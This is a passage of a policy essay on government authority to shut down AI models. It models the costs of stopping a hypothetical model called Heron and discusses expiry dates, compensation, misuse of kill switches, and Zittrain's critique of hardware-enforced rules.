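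The campaign group ControlAI wants a faster and broader stop, and argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments should prepare to switch off several companies' systems at once. This would help if the same danger appeared in several models. But a mistaken shutdown would do much more harm, because customers would have no other supplier to turn to.

### Comparing the harm of waiting with the cost of an outage

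Suppose a researcher tells the authority that a simple trick makes Heron attack power grids for anyone who asks. Let *p* be the probability that the report is right. If it is right and Heron stays online, assume a 1% chance each day that somebody causes a blackout with €10 billion of damage. The expected harm of waiting is then

p × 0.01 × €10 billion = p × €100 million a day

A full stop prevents this harm but costs customers €20 million a day in lost work. A partial restriction, which lets only vetted customers use Heron for security work, costs €4 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm. The table shows the expected damage plus the cost of each restriction, in millions of euros a day.

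| Chance that the report is right | Leave Heron running | Partial restriction | Full stop | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 4.4 | 20 | Leave it running |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 20 | Partial restriction |
| 50% | 50 | 14 | 20 | Partial restriction |
| 90% | 90 | 22 | 20 | Full stop |

The partial restriction is cheapest when *p* is between 5% and 80%, but that range depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the blackout would cost €100 billion, a full stop is cheapest when *p* is above 8%.

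A partial restriction is also an option only if somebody has built a tool for it. Some companies already sell such tools. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. If Marlowe has no such tool, the authority must choose between a full stop and no stop, and a full stop is cheaper once *p* passes 20%.

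Officials also learn more as time passes, which is the main argument for an expiry date. Suppose *p* is 50% and Marlowe has no partial restriction ready. Stopping Heron prevents €50 million of expected harm a day at a cost of €20 million, a net gain of €90 million over a three-day review. Reviewers then find that the trick gives attackers almost nothing new, and *p* falls to 2%. Each further day of the stop still costs €20 million but prevents only €2 million of expected harm. If the order runs for 30 days, the other 27 days produce a net loss of €486 million, more than five times the gain from the first three.

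An order that expired after three days would avoid that loss, but if the review is merely late, *p* is still 50%, and switching Heron back on adds €30 million a day to the expected cost. Rasser would let an order lapse when the agency misses a deadline. That puts useful pressure on an agency that is dragging its feet, but it could also release a dangerous model because the agency was overwhelmed. It would be safer to let the agency renew the order for a few days at a time, before its investigation is finished, by explaining to a judge why the danger remains.

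A long stop can become too expensive even if nobody learns anything new about the risk. If an outage costs €20 million on the first day, and the daily cost then rises by €2 million a day as backup staff tire and customers lose contracts, it reaches €50 million after 15 days, which equals the expected harm at *p* = 50%.

No official will know these numbers accurately, and the 1% daily chance of an attack is especially hard to estimate. Writing them down would still help, because a court could see what the official assumed. A government may reasonably accept a higher cost than the table suggests, since it can compensate people for lost work but can't bring back those who die in a blackout.

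### What to do when other models have the same ability

The example assumes that attackers can't use another model. If half of them could, a full stop would prevent only half the harm, and *p* would have to exceed 40% to justify it. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) therefore wants the government to show that the same capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems before it restricts an American hosted model. Anthropic made much the same argument about Fable 5.

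This question is sensible, but it would make a poor absolute requirement, because once two models had the same dangerous ability, each could be used to justify leaving the other alone. One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would help by making the agency hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard. An authority worried about Heron would then have to look at Heron's American competitors as well. If a foreign open-weight model had the same ability, the authority would have to ask how much effort a stop would still add for an attacker.

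Maldonado would also give the company the details in confidence and a fixed period to repair its safeguards before the government took further action, as security researchers commonly do when they find a flaw in ordinary software. That suits a narrow jailbreak, but if a jailbreak lets anybody attack a power grid, the authority should restrict Heron first and let Marlowe repair the safeguards while the restriction is in force.

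### Misuse, sabotage and lost customers

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, who thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse a government AI kill switch than to stop a cyberattack with it. He also thinks any government switch for an information system endangers free speech. Congress dropped a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch partly because of similar fears.

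Recent events give his warning some support. In March 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, paused the government's earlier ban on Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI*, Lin questioned the national security reasons for the ban and wrote that it appeared "designed to punish" the company. The R Street Institute argues that the June order is now a standing tool against any company a government finds inconvenient.

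But the government issued the June order without a kill switch law. If Congress refused to write one, officials would still have export controls, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, calls the "least answerable instrument" available. Rozenshtein wants Congress to replace this improvised use of export controls with real standards and a defined process. A new law would reduce misuse only if it also limited the older powers. The Kill Switch bill doesn't limit them, so an official who could not prove an incident under the new law could still send another export letter.

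Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the minimum the government requires instead of competing to be safer. This can happen, as Knight Capital showed when its controls failed shortly after it certified them. But this risk is a better reason to test the switch than to have none, because customers can't easily compare how well two companies would carry out an emergency shutdown.

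Other critics worry about the switch itself. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion article by lawyers and technologists, argues that a mandatory switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure. An attacker who gained control of Heron's switch could cut off every hospital that relied on Heron. The danger would be greatest with one central switch for the whole industry. Under the bill, each company would keep its own switch, so an attacker would have to break into them one at a time.

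Foreign customers may also leave. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work among several suppliers, and thinks the June order helped Chinese developers whose open-weight models Washington can't recall. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, writes that allied governments now know their access depends on an American decision. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* collects angry reactions from French politicians of nearly every party.

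None of this shows how many customers have left, and politicians had their own reasons to promote European technology. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the popular claim that the order was a weapon aimed at Europe, since Americans lost access too. He also thinks that giving up the best American models would make European hospitals and banks easier to attack. He objects to the procedure, including the lack of any notice to allies. A better law could require notice, but a foreign customer would still depend on a decision by a government it can't vote out.

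### Who pays for a mistaken stop

The Kill Switch bill has no compensation clause, and neither Anthropic's framework nor Rasser's article proposes one. In the example, an 18-day stop at €20 million a day would cost customers €360 million. If the government never pays for a mistake, an official may stop Heron too readily, because any blackout would be a scandal and the customers' losses would not come out of the department's budget. If the government always pays, a small agency may be afraid to order a stop at all.

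A compromise would be for the government to pay compensation only when a court finds that the official had no reasonable basis for the order. It would owe nothing if the official acted on good evidence that later proved wrong. Customers should have a stronger claim than Marlowe, because they had no say in its safeguards. They could also claim from Marlowe if its carelessness caused the stop. Until a law settles who must compensate them, customers will mostly have to protect themselves through contracts and backup suppliers.

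### Rules that nobody can refuse to enforce

Courts and compensation correct mistakes after the fact. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, the American law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2008) argued that such corrections are harder when a machine enforces the rule. He was writing about devices that their makers can change after selling them. In 2006 a Texas court ruled that the satellite television company EchoStar had infringed a patent, and ordered it to disable the recording function in millions of boxes already in people's homes. EchoStar could do this by sending the boxes an update. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote, but it showed that a judge could have devices in people's homes disabled without sending anyone there. A court could issue the same kind of order for a chip that needs a new licence every month.

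Zittrain is concerned partly about errors. An American service that helped Iranians get around their government's censorship also tried to block pornography by refusing any web address containing the letters "ass". This blocked usembassy.state.gov, a mistake that a human censor would probably have noticed.

A hardware lock also stops people who have a good excuse for breaking the rules. Even when a law carries a severe penalty, officials can be lenient with someone who broke it under duress. Suppose a hospital's licence for its chips has expired, and a doctor needs them overnight to read emergency scans. If only the law prohibited their use, the doctor could read the scans and a prosecutor could decide not to bring charges, but a lock would keep the chips from running.

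Some disobedience turns out to be useful. Film and television companies opposed the video recorder, then earned a great deal from the rental business it created. If they could have disabled every recorder remotely, they might never have discovered that rentals were profitable.

Zittrain's most important point is that the people who carry out a government's orders can refuse or expose them. Police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials leak plans they think are wrong. When the FBI used a car's built-in microphone to listen to the people inside, the public found out only because the manufacturer objected in court. A government that can act through a few device makers needs far fewer people to agree, and a repressive government can use the same technology.

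On the moral side, Zittrain argues that in a completely controlled environment, nobody can tell whether people behave well because of their character or just because they have no alternative. Zittrain also wrote an essay, *Perfect Enforcement on Tomorrow's Internet*, for a 2008 collection on regulation by technology edited by the legal scholars Roger Brownsword and Karen Yeung.

Courts cannot undo some harms, such as an engineered epidemic. Zittrain largely accepts this as a limit on his presumption against perfect enforcement, which applies where later remedies work well. He grants that complete removal might be ideal for nuclear weapon designs, and that few people would defend the freedom to murder.

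This reply is strong for a control that blocks only the catastrophic act, such as a classifier that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen. It is much weaker for a hardware lock, which would stop the hospital's scans along with everything else on the chip. Officials could also describe almost any danger as irreversible. Amodei thinks stronger measures than his own proposal may become necessary if AI systems become like "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he does not want to adopt them yet. Locks on chips that hospitals use would be easier to justify at that stage than now.

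### Review rights that a hardware lock could include

Time to appeal is the easiest right to build in. With a 30-day licence, the law could require the authority to announce any refusal to renew ten days before the licence expires, so that the owner could go to court while the chips still worked. A dangerous owner would get the same ten days, so in an emergency the authority would still have to order the operator to stop.

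The refusal could be a signed message that names the responsible official and gives a reason. If the system also copied every refusal to a log that judges and legislators could read, a pattern of refusals against one company would be hard to hide.

An automatic expiry is hard to build because a chip that receives no new licence can't distinguish between an authority that refused one, an authority that is offline, and a message that the owner blocked. If the chip started working again after a period without messages, any owner could escape the lock by unplugging the network cable. The chip therefore has to stay locked until it receives permission, even after the legal order has lapsed.

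The practical solution is to give a court its own key. If the authority missed its deadline, a judge could then issue a one-week licence without the authority's cooperation. The drawback is that somebody might steal this second key.

Designers could also leave users some room to disobey a stop order. A hospital's chips might hold a reserve of 72 hours at full speed, which staff could unlock once without permission. The chips would record the use, and staff would have to explain it afterwards. But eight chips with the same reserve could run a banned model with a trillion weights for three days. The reserve should therefore go only to registered hospitals and similar services and, where possible, be too small to run the largest models. An investigator could later excuse a doctor who had unlocked it to read emergency scans, and prosecute someone who had used it for an attack.
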